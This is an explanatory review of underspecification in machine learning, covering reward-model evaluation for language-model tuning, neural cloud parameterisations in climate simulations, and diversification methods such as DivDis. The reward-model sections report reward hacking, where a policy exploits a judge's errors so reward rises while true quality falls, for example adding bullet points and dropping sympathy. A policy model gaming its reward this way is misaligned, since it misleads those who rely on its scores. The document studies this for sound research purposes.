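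Distrusting answers on which the ensemble's members disagree will not catch every such error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement reveals only the errors specific to individual judges. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty about inputs far from their training data. A policy can drift to kinds of answers that no member has seen, where they all extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

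Using unrelated models does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different families judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and their average judgement served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge.

Averaging can also discard useful differences. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, trained many small scoring heads on top of one shared network, using the same preference data for each. The heads' average often did worse than a single well-chosen head, especially on data unlike the training set. They then used a few labelled pairs from the intended use to give more weight to the heads that judged those pairs correctly. On a dataset about harmlessness,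 this raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, compared with 73.3% for a reward model fine-tuned on harmlessness data. The method can only favour behaviours that some heads have already learned.

### Accuracy and best-of-n

A developer choosing between reward models usually compares their accuracy on a public benchmark. Theory supports this for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best of those answers, because only the order of the scores affects the choice.

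Most tests of real reward models find a useful relationship between their benchmark scores and how well they select answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores chose better answers to coding and mathematics problems. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also found a strong correlation between its benchmark and best-of-n results. An exception is *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which concerns the preferences of individual users. Its benchmark had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results, and two older benchmarks had 0.09.

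Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-n directly with PPO. They trained ten reward models on preference data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels. Each model took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated how much of the possible improvement the substitute achieved:

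share achieved = (J_substitute − J_start) / (J_true − J_start)

J is the average true reward of a policy, and the subscripts denote the policy tuned with the substitute, the starting policy and the policy tuned with the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. These estimates are probably high, because reversing labels produces reward models with a wide range of accuracy, and a wide range strengthens a correlation, as it did for the image classifiers of Miller and colleagues. Even so, reward models of similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

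Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They solved their equations numerically, but the result has a simple form:

real share of the apparent gain = cos²(180° × (1 − accuracy))

If errors were independent noise, then under these assumptions about 90% of any increase in the score would be real at 90% accuracy, 50% at 75% accuracy, and 35% at 70% accuracy. Accuracy alone would determine how far to trust a high score, but the experiments did not fit this prediction. With one model as the true reward, optimisation caused almost no decline in quality, but with another it caused a clear decline for nearly all the substitutes, including some of similar accuracy. Independent noise reduces the real gain but never makes further optimisation harmful on average, so the errors in the second case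 must have been systematic.

### Why accuracy predicts less in reinforcement learning

One reason, which Razin and colleagues identified, is that reinforcement learning depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. A reward model can rank every answer correctly while giving them all nearly the same score, which gives the policy little signal about which answers to make more likely. The speed of learning depends on the variance of the reward across the answers that the policy tends to give. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

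They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, treating the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did.

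After one pass through the data, improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The negative correlations are weak evidence of a general pattern, because there were only six reward models and the researchers built one to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer training runs, which give the policy more opportunity to exploit errors.

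In this experiment, the reward model trained only on the public dataset was 76% accurate on that dataset but 59% accurate on the policy's own answers. Tuning a policy with such reward models worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on answers by the model being tuned. The two results may be compatible, because reversing labels probably makes a reward model worse on all kinds of answers, whereas changing the source of its training answers makes it better on some and worse on others.

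Wen and colleagues found that the quality of the test answers mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, since an optimised policy produces mostly good answers. For best-of-n, comparing middling answers with poor ones worked better. Rewording the test prompts weakened the correlation for PPO but affected it less for best-of-n.

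### Dependence on the policy

The best reward model also depends on which policy it will train. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to tune several language models and found that no single reward model was best for all of them. Malik and colleagues report that performance under PPO can drop sharply when the reward model comes from a different model family than the policy, even if the reward model has a high benchmark score.

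Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why some mistakes in a reward model do no damage. In their simplified setting, each answer y has a number called a logit that sets its probability P(y), and training changes the logit at the rate:

rate of change = P(y) × (reward of y − average reward)

An error in the reward for an answer y has little effect if P(y), the probability that the policy gives that answer, is close to zero. Exactly how low a bad answer scores usually doesn't matter either, provided that it stays below the average. Some errors help. If a mediocre answer is common and an excellent one is rare, correct rewards can first make the policy concentrate on the mediocre answer and stay there for a long time. Scoring the mediocre answer too low avoids this.

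Shang and colleagues tuned four language models with 13 reward models each, choosing reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores. They also devised a modified accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when the rejected answers score below the policy's average reward. This measure usually predicted the tuned model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were below 0.4 for all versions of accuracy, and some were negative. A narrow range of benchmark scores cannot explain this weak relationship.

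### Correct choices for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write an explanation before choosing an answer, and researchers can check these explanations for shortcuts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. The researchers used each model to tune the same eight-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy tuned with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one tuned with RRM-32B collapsed.

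The two reward models differed in their explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an explanation that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. One such mismatch is preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. A policy tuned on that judgement could learn to add bullet points and drop the sympathy. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random seeds, but it shows the same pattern of equal validation scores and different results.

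Lai and colleagues then compared several reward models. The quality of the tuned policy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with ordinary accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of pairs that had both a correct choice and a matching explanation.

The low correlations for ordinary accuracy depend heavily on RRM-32B. When recalculated from the published scores of the other six reward models, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy was a fair guide to those six models but did not predict that RRM-32B would fail badly. The stricter measure also has a weakness, because another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference explanations and judged the matches.

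A reward model's accuracy can be a good guide to how well it will work in reinforcement learning when the true reward is simple to state and measure. *RoboReward* (2026) trained reward models to judge videos of simulated robots, using the simulator's record of success or progress as the correct answer. More accurate reward models produced better robot policies, and the correlation was strong. The researchers measured accuracy by the average size of the error in the score, so a model could not count as accurate by ranking attempts correctly while giving them all nearly the same score.

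## Neural networks placed inside climate simulations

A neural network inside a climate simulation also changes its own later inputs, but through simulated physics instead of optimisation pressure. Its output alters the temperature and humidity of the simulated air, which become its next input. An offline test runs the network alone on stored data, as ordinary validation does, while an online test runs it inside the simulation. A network can score well offline and still make the simulation drift or crash.

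### Why climate models approximate clouds

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, typically about 100 km wide, and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Most clouds are too small to represent on such a grid. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (Bracco, Brajart and colleagues, 2024) notes that convective clouds range from centimetres to hundreds of kilometres across. Modellers therefore use a parameterisation, a formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a column from the column's average state. Traditional parameterisations are based on empirical relationships and simplified theory.

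Simulations with a grid of a few kilometres can represent storm clouds directly, but they require too much computation for long climate runs. Another option is to place a small cloud simulation inside every column of an ordinary climate model, which can multiply the model's computation by 100 to 10,000. Either kind of simulation can supply training examples that pair the state of a column with the heating and moistening that the clouds produced. A network trained on these examples can then replace the cloud calculation and use much less computation.

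Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics*, write the combined model as:

dxᵢ/dt = gᵢ(x, t) + f(xᵢ; θ)

Here x is the state of the whole atmosphere and xᵢ is the state of column i. The function g covers the known physics, such as the movement of air between columns, and f is the network, with weights θ. Offline training fits f to stored values of xᵢ, but online the values of xᵢ depend on f's outputs at earlier steps.

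### How a small error grows

Let dₜ be a small deviation in one quantity, such as the humidity of a column, from its correct value at time step t. A simplified version of an equation in Shu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Sounding the Black Box*, describes how it changes:

dₜ₊₁ = A dₜ + e

At each step, the existing deviation grows or shrinks by a factor A, which depends partly on the network, and the network adds a new error e. When a column is slightly too moist, the deviation shrinks if the network dries the column but can grow if the network adds moisture.

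With A = 0.99, the deviation levels off at 100 times e. With A = 1.01, it would be about two million times e after 1,000 steps, or three weeks of simulated weather at 30 minutes per step. The equation stops applying well before the deviation gets that large, but by then the column may be in a state that never occurred in training.

Offline error depends little on how the network's output changes when the input moves in a direction where the stored data hardly vary. Two networks can therefore have equal offline error but different values of A, which is how underspecification can arise here.

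*Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2024) traces such a drift. In the simulation that supplied the network's training data, cloud below about −20 °C is always ice. Ten months into a run with the network, a large amount of liquid cloud had built up near the top of the tropical troposphere, where the air is far colder than −20 °C. The network failed to remove this cloud and kept making predictions from inputs unlike any in its training data, and errors in monthly temperature rose above 10 K.

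Hu and colleagues then had the network predict only the total amount of cloud and used the temperature to determine how much of it was liquid. They also had the simulation delete any cloud above the tropopause, the stable layer that normally stops storm clouds from rising further. With both changes, the temperature error stayed around 2 K.

The first change barely affected the overall offline R². At high altitudes, however, the original network had almost no skill at predicting changes in liquid cloud, while the revised one had a very high R². Calculating offline R² separately by height, a form of stratified test, revealed the original network's weakness, but only the online run showed how much damage it could do.

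### A more accurate network that crashed

Brenowitz and colleagues compared a neural network with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained both on the same data from a 40-day simulation with a 3 km grid, then placed each in a model with a 200 km grid. The network had a higher offline R² for heating at every height, although its global average was more biased.

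When run inside the climate simulation, the network made it crash after about seven days, while the simulation with the random forest completed the planned ten. The crash probably came from unfamiliar states that the coupled model itself created. Unfamiliar weather is an unlikely explanation because the simulations started on 5 August and the training data covered 5 to 31 August.

A random forest averages outputs from its training data, so it can never produce a value more extreme than those outputs, whereas a neural network can when it extrapolates. This limit explains why the forest kept running, but it does not guarantee a realistic climate. The forest's simulated atmosphere gradually became too dry, and the traditional parameterisation drifted less. For the first five days, both learned versions gave better forecasts than the traditional one.

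The experiment shows that a better offline score does not guarantee stability. Because it used only one neural network and one random forest, it does not show how much networks from the same pipeline differ.

### Nearly three thousand networks on a simplified planet

In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran a far larger test. They simulated an ocean-covered planet with fixed sea temperatures and a permanent southern summer. The training data came from a version of the climate model with a small cloud simulation in each column of atmosphere. The networks received the state of a column and predicted its heating and moistening over the next half-hour.

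The researchers compared nine designs, eight of which changed one feature of a standard design, such as an input or the loss function. For each design, they trained 330 networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters, including the number of layers and the learning rate, which gave 2,970 networks. They then ran each network online for a simulated year.

The table gives the share of simulations that crashed, the median online temperature error among the rest, and the change in average offline heating error from the standard design's 1.93 K per day. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the standard design.

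| Design | Crashed within a year | Online error (K) | Change in offline error (K per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.3% | 3.48 | – |
| Specific humidity instead of relative humidity | 83.3%* | 3.61 | +0.029* |
| No data from the previous time step | 90.0%* | 4.28* | +0.567* |
| No wind | 55.5% | 3.48 | +0.005 |
| No ozone | 43.9%* | 3.69* | +0.004 |
| No solar angle | 46.1%* | 3.34 | +0.002 |
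| Absolute-error loss | 24.8%* | 4.64* | −0.023* |
| No dropout | 71.5%* | 2.51* | −0.077* |
| Training on three climates | 30.0%* | 3.24* | −0.001 |

Across all nine designs, 1,658 simulations (56%) crashed. Lin and colleagues had expected offline error, online error and stability to improve together. All three measures did worsen when the researchers removed data from the previous time step, but other changes had mixed effects.

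These networks differed in hyperparameters as well as seed, and their offline errors were not all equal, so a fairer test of underspecification is to compare designs with the same average offline error. Training on three climates instead of one changed the average error by 0.001 K per day, or about 0.05%, but cut the crash rate from 57% to 30%. The two added climates had seas 4 K warmer and 4 K colder, so fewer of the states that arose online probably fell outside the training data.

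Removing ozone or the solar angle also left offline error almost unchanged and reduced crashes, although removing ozone raised online error. Lin and colleagues speculate that redundant inputs encourage a network to learn correlations that do not hold outside the training data. Offline error on the original climate would not have helped an engineer choose between these designs and the standard one. But the comparisons use averages over 330 varied networks, and they measure the effect of deliberate changes rather than of the random seed.

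Offline error predicted online error well in much of the experiment. Among simulations that finished, the rank correlation between the two was 0.855 for the standard design. It fell to 0.353 for networks trained without dropout, and the corresponding correlation for moisture was only 0.194, which was not statistically significant. Dropout strength had varied at random between networks and was a major cause of differences in both kinds of error. Removing dropout probably narrowed the range of offline errors, which would weaken the correlation.

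### Lower offline error with opposite effects online

Removing dropout and changing the loss function each lowered offline error. Without dropout, more simulations crashed, but those that finished were more accurate. With the new loss function, fewer simulations crashed, but those that finished had larger errors. Lin and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but it may lie in how each change affects training.

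Dropout disables parts of a network at random, which discourages heavy reliance on a few inputs but reduces precision. A network trained without dropout can therefore fit the detailed simulation more closely, both offline and online. However, it may also respond more sharply to an unfamiliar input, which would make a small deviation more likely to grow.

The change of loss replaced squared error with absolute error. Predicting the mean of the possible outcomes minimises the average squared error, while predicting the median minimises the average absolute error. Suppose that clouds in a certain state produce no heating nine times out of ten and 10 K per day the tenth time. The mean is 1 K per day and the median is 0. Predicting the median gives a lower average absolute error than predicting the mean, 1.0 compared with 1.8, but omits all the heating. A simulated year has 17,520 half-hour steps,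 so even a much smaller bias could shift the climate considerably. Avoiding extreme predictions could also make crashes less likely.

The results could also reflect which simulations avoided crashing. If the new loss only kept poor simulations running, it would raise the median error without making any network worse. Lin and colleagues checked this by tracking the median error over time, including simulations that had not yet crashed, and concluded that this effect did not explain the differences.

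### How many runs a comparison needs

Online results varied so much within each design that a few runs could easily be misleading. The network with the smallest temperature biases by latitude used specific humidity, which usually made simulations less stable. A researcher who trained only that network might have recommended specific humidity.

Lin and colleagues estimated the number of networks needed per design with the formula:

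n = (z₁ + z₂)² / [6γ(P − 0.5)²]

P is the probability that a random run from one design has a larger error than a random run from the other, and γ is the share of runs that finish. z₁ = 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and z₂ = 1.64 to a 5% significance level in a one-sided test. For the effect of ozone on temperature error, P was about 0.421 and γ was 0.427, which gives 384 networks per design. A two-sided test, like those in the main analysis, would need nearly 490 networks.

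By the same method, it would take 312 networks per design to detect the effect of training on three climates, but only 29 to detect the effect of removing dropout. The researchers therefore recommend at least a few dozen runs for large effects and hundreds for small ones. A more stable baseline would need fewer runs, because fewer would be lost to crashes.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

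In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) later separated the effect of the random seed from that of the design. They used six architectures: five adapted from the winners of a public competition to emulate cloud simulations, and the U-Net from Hu and colleagues. They trained each architecture in five ways with three seeds, which produced 90 networks, and tested them in a coarse simulation with realistic geography for up to five simulated years.

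Offline R² hardly varied between seeds, but online results sometimes did. With extra inputs, only one of three copies of the Pao Model, the third-placed team's architecture, completed its simulation. With the original inputs and a different loss function, one copy of the same architecture crashed in the fourth simulated year. One copy of another architecture ran with persistently high temperature errors. These cases are the closest matches to the retrained medical and language models, because the copies had nearly equal validation scores and differed only in their seed. Three copies of each are enough to show that the seed matters, but too few to estimate how often a copy will fail.

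The extra inputs improved offline R² for every architecture, but their online effects varied. Copies of the Squeezeformer, the winning team's architecture, crashed within ten simulated days. ConvNeXt, which had drifted badly with the original inputs, now had the lowest online temperature error of any architecture.

Most networks trained with the original inputs and loss ran for five years without drifting, so stability was no longer rare, at least on this coarse grid. But all the architectures underestimated the amount of water in the tropical atmosphere, so retraining with another seed would not fix that error. Some shared errors may still have been avoidable. For example, nearly all the networks had similar biases in their offline predictions of cloud, but the predictions the top two teams submitted to the competition did not. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* suggests that a constraint built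 into all 90 networks may have caused these biases.

### Physical limits and decade-long simulations

Limits on a network's output can prevent some crashes. *CondensNet* (2025) identified excessive water vapour during condensation as a key cause of instability and added a correction for it to the network. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested several limits on a network that calculates how cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow form and change. They trained it on 12 days of data from a simulation with a 5 km grid and ran it in a model with an 80 km grid.

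The simulations crashed within days without a rule preventing negative amounts of water. With that rule, they could run for several years. With a second rule that kept changes within the range observed in training, they ran for the full ten years. The rules usually changed the output at fewer than 0.1% of grid points in a time step. Such rare errors contribute little to an average offline score but can still stop a simulation.

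More training data also helped. Increasing the number of examples from 200,000 to 20 million raised offline R² from 0.67 to 0.74 and extended the stable period from five days to at least ten years. Networks with higher R² nearly always ran longer. The one exception was a network with an R² of 0.7215, which lasted 1.3 years, while another with 0.7133 lasted two. These results only partly support Sarauer and colleagues' conclusion that offline skill is not a good measure of stability. Offline R² ranked the networks well, but no one could have predicted from it that 0.733 was enough for six years and 0.742 for at least ten.

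A stable simulation can still have an inaccurate climate. Forcing every grid cell to conserve water kept the simulation running but put clouds at the wrong heights. The final version simulated the climate about as well as the traditional scheme but did not reduce its long-term errors. When the researchers tuned both versions to match observations, the version with the network did as well as the traditional one in January but worse in July. All the training data came from the northern winter, which may explain the difference.

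### Training inside the running simulation

Another remedy is to train the network on the states it creates. *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (Rasp, 2019) proposes running a detailed simulation alongside the coarse model and continually nudging the detailed simulation towards the coarse model's state. The detailed simulation then provides correct outputs for inputs that the original training data lacked. Rasp demonstrated the idea on a simple set of equations that imitates some features of the atmosphere.

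A more direct method is to run the coupled model for several steps, compare the result with a reference and adjust the network's weights to reduce the accumulated error. The loss then includes the effect of early errors on later inputs, which offline training leaves out. *NORi* (2025) used this method to model mixing in the upper ocean after offline training had produced instability within a few time steps.

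Adjusting the weights this way requires calculating how a change in the network's output at one step affects the simulation at later steps. Most climate models cannot do this without extensive rewriting. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) adds that large systems can limit the length of the training window and the resolution.

Shu and colleagues trained the network without rewriting the simulator. They changed the network's outputs slightly, ran the simulator forward and estimated how each change affected later states. They tested the method on five physical systems, including a three-dimensional ocean model. On a simulation of two substances separating, a network trained offline reduced the coarse simulator's mean squared error by 41%. Further training with their method increased the reduction to 91% and achieved 97% of the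 improvement possible with exact derivatives. They have not yet applied the method to a full climate model.

NeuralGCM, an atmospheric model from Google, was built to allow training through the whole simulation. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) reports that 22 of 37 40-year simulations with the original version were stable. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability* (2025) used a version that holds the global average surface pressure constant, and all 37 of its simulations from 1980 to 2023 were stable.

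Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, trained another version on simulations that lengthened from six hours to five days. All 37 of its 20-year simulations were stable, as were 731 of 732 simulations lasting 22 years. This is strong evidence that the model stays stable far beyond the training period. But each group of simulations used a single trained model started from different weather, so the results do not show whether a model trained with another seed would be equally stable.

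NeuralGCM has also passed some tests in warmer climates. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) raised sea temperatures by up to 4 K, which is more than they vary from year to year in most regions. Global average temperature and rainfall changed much as they do in conventional climate models. Warming in the upper atmosphere and changes in stratospheric winds matched those models less closely, even though Chen and colleagues held the global average surface pressure constant to keep the simulations stable.

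## Ways to narrow the choice among equally accurate models

Any method of choosing among models with the same held-out accuracy has to use other information. An engineer can write stress tests, collect labels where the model will be used, or build a requirement into training. Each of these has worked in some experiments and failed in others.

### What a few retrained copies can reveal

Two runs that clearly differ on a stress test are enough to show that a pipeline is underspecified. Several runs that all pass are much weaker evidence. Suppose a share p of a pipeline's runs have some fault, and an engineer trains n copies:

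chance that no copy has the fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one run in ten is bad, ten copies will miss the fault 35% of the time. The engineer would need 29 copies to reduce that risk to 5%. The same formula gives the largest share of bad runs that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with n clean ones:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the share of bad runs | Chance of missing a fault that affects one run in ten |
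|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% |

The calculation assumes that the copies are a random sample of the models the pipeline could return. If they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint, the bound does not cover models from a new pretraining run. The calculation also assumes that each model is clearly either good or bad. When scores vary by degree, it is better to use a few runs to estimate the spread, as with the reporting threshold for speech recognisers.

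A developer who plans to deploy one particular model can test it directly. Testing copies trained with other random seeds shows whether a good result is likely to survive retraining and which flaws another seed might avoid. In an appendix, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes 20 copies of word2vec, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers. The copies scored between 76.2% and 76.7% on a test of analogies. All had strong gender associations, but on three tests of racial associations, whether the result was statistically significant often depended on the seed. A developer could therefore look for a seed with weaker racial associations, but would have to change something else to weaken the gender associations.

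### Why passing one stress test says little about another

One option is to train several copies of a model and keep the one that does best on a stress test, which requires only the extra training. But a copy that does well on one test may not do well on another. BERT models that did well on word order were no better than the others at handling misspelled text, and image classifiers that did well on drawings were no better at recognising objects from odd angles. Each test changes the inputs in a particular way, and the effect on a model depends on what its training left to chance. In the random-feature networks, the harm from a shift depended on how closely its direction matched a network's own errors, so a result for one direction gives no information about an unrelated one.

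The number of training runs needed to find a suitable model grows quickly with the number of requirements. If half of all runs meet each of five unrelated requirements, one run in 32 meets all five. An engineer would need 95 runs for a 95% chance of finding such a model.

A model can have good average accuracy on a shifted test set and still do poorly on one recognisable kind of input. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) searched widely used shift benchmarks for groups of similar examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy were not more accurate after the shift. It found such groups even in benchmarks where the two accuracies were strongly positively correlated overall.

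For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues prefer good practice for building stress tests to a fixed set of benchmarks. Depending on how it will use a model, a hospital may need one that keeps working over time, when its patients change, or when it reorganises its wards.

### Labels from the place of use

Testing the models on labelled examples from the place of use covers everything that is different about that place, including differences nobody thought of. Few labels may be needed, because only cases where the models disagree help to choose between them. Suppose two models give different yes-or-no answers for 10% of a clinic's patients, and one of them is right in 80% of those cases. With labels for seven of these cases, the better model will be right on most of them 97% of the time. An engineer who picked patients at random would need to label about 70 to include seven such cases.

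Teney and colleagues tried random labelling on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. They set aside 1% of the images from the final test hospital, fewer than 1,000, and found a 99.87% correlation between the models' accuracy on them and their accuracy on the rest. The models had deliberately varied accuracies, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Images from one slide also resemble each other, so new slides from the same hospital might give a weaker correlation. Still, a few hundred labels would have been enough to avoid the worst models.

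The Camelyon17 dataset includes a validation hospital that supplied no training data. Its data were a poor substitute for data from the test hospital, because the models that did best at the validation hospital were typically not the ones that did best at the test hospital. Teney and colleagues conclude that choosing a model without labeled data from the place where it will be used remains an unsolved problem for this dataset.

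### DivDis: several answers from one network

Labels can only help an engineer choose among the models they already have. If every training run learns the same shortcut, no selection method will find an alternative. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed DivDis, which trains a network to produce alternatives on purpose. In addition to labelled training data, it needs unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used, called target data.

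Their running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could go by either the animal or the background. Unlabelled target photographs include some cows in deserts, on which the two rules differ. DivDis works as follows:

1. The engineer builds one network with several output layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers. Most of the experiments used two heads.
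2. Training teaches every head to predict the correct labels on the training data.
3. At the same time, training makes the heads' predictions on the target data as close to statistically independent as possible.
4. The engineer ranks the target examples by how much the heads disagree, labels the top few (usually 16), and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

The training loss has three parts:

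loss = Σ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_balance(fᵢ)

L_label is the ordinary prediction loss of head fᵢ on the training data. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. L_balance keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, because a head that called everything a camel would also have zero mutual information with the others. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part.

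Asking the heads simply to disagree would not work as well, because a head could do so by reversing every answer of the other while using the same features. Mutual information rules this out. If both heads say "cow" half the time and agree on a share a of the target data, then:

MI = ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

This is 0.69 when the heads always agree, 0.69 when they always disagree, and zero when they agree on exactly half the examples.

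Each DivDis training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one. The main test used a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Lee, Yao and Finn measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, while two independently trained networks with the same selection step reached 36.0%. Both of those networks had learned to rely on the background, so neither was a good choice. With four target labels, DivDis also beat two methods that used 128 labels for further training. On Camelyon17, it reached 90.4% at the new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data.

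DivDis did less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while a rival method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with group labels and 40.6% without them.

### How the diversity methods held up

The mutual information term in DivDis pushes the heads towards agreeing on half of the target data, which is right only if the true rule and the shortcut also agree on half of that data. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a similar method, D-BAT, which trains a second model to disagree with the first as often as possible. This suits target data where the two rules always conflict.

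In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods while varying how often the two rules agreed. Each method did best when its assumption held, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points when it did not. Replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and the network that worked well for one dataset did not work well for another. With D-BAT, the better architecture also depended on the unlabelled images, even though the labelled training data stayed the same. A simple network reached 89.2% on one set and 55.4% on another, while a ResNet-18 reached 56.7% and 77.0%.

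Adding heads did not help DivDis in one comparison on Waterbirds, where it scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, even though Benoit and colleagues always used the true labels to pick the best head. They also prove that for n target images there can be 2n − 1 models that all fit the training data, agree with each other on no more than half the images, and do no better than guessing. Disagreement alone therefore does not lead to the right rule. The method works when the network's design and pretraining already make the right rule one of the easiest to learn.

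Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tried to relax the assumption about the target data. ACE trains two heads to disagree only on the target examples where they already disagree most. The engineer supplies a lower bound on how often the two rules conflict. Across six datasets, ACE with a bound of 10% was the best method when the rules conflicted on 10% of the target data, but its accuracy declined as conflicts became more common. With a bound of 50%, it was the best when the rules conflicted on 50% or more of the data, but did badly below that. The engineer can therefore make a looser guess with ACE than with DivDis, but a wrong guess can still reduce accuracy substantially. Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the rate from the validation loss, which needs no target labels.

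Most of these tests use datasets with one deliberate shortcut. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) instead used ordinary ImageNet training data in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. With each method, they trained five versions of the last two layers of one pretrained network and averaged the five predictions. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers, and on the art and cartoons of ImageNet-R.

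| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| Five models with varied training settings | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| DivDis | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Rubinstein and colleagues' method | 43.0% | 48.7% |

DivDis did worse than a single model on both tests, although its unlabelled data came from ImageNet-R. Even its best member for each test still did worse, with 35.8% and 40.8%. The new method encourages disagreement on training images with a high loss, so it needs no target data. Its success suggests that some deliberate diversity can help at this scale, but the experiment retrained only two layers, so it is a limited test of how DivDis would perform if the whole network were trained.

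Disagreement can also signal that an input is unfamiliar. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads to label clean images correctly and to disagree on blurred copies, which the engineer can make without visiting the place of use. Training models to disagree may reduce their accuracy, however. The version of Rubinstein and colleagues' method that best detected corrupted photographs was 1.0% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, so anyone who used it would need another model to classify images.

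### Counting the distinct models that fit

The method of Teney and colleagues also trains several models to differ, but it compares what they respond to rather than what they answer. For each image x, the input gradient ∇f(x) shows which small changes to the pixels would most alter model f's prediction. Training adds a penalty for each pair of models:

penalty = cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

The penalty is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, meaning that the changes to an image that most affect one model do not affect the other. Two models can meet this condition simply by relying on a few different isolated pixels, so Teney and colleagues add a second penalty for gradients that point away from the directions in which natural images vary. They estimate these directions from unlabelled images.

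They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label. Ordinary training produced a model that used only the handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 99.8% when the digit was informative and about 50% when only one of the other pictures was. Training 1,024 models with the first penalty alone, and taking the best one for each of the four tests, gave an average accuracy of 71.9%. With both penalties and some further training, eight models gave 84.8%, close to the 85.5% that training on the test conditions would give.

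The number of models that can satisfy both penalties and still fit the labels also measures underspecification. If an engineer trains ten models and only three reach a low loss, about three separate rules fit the data. The upper limit is the number of independent ways in which the images vary, estimated at 24 for the collages. However, a model could also fail to reach a low loss because the training was difficult, and Teney and colleagues left a thorough check of this measure to later work.

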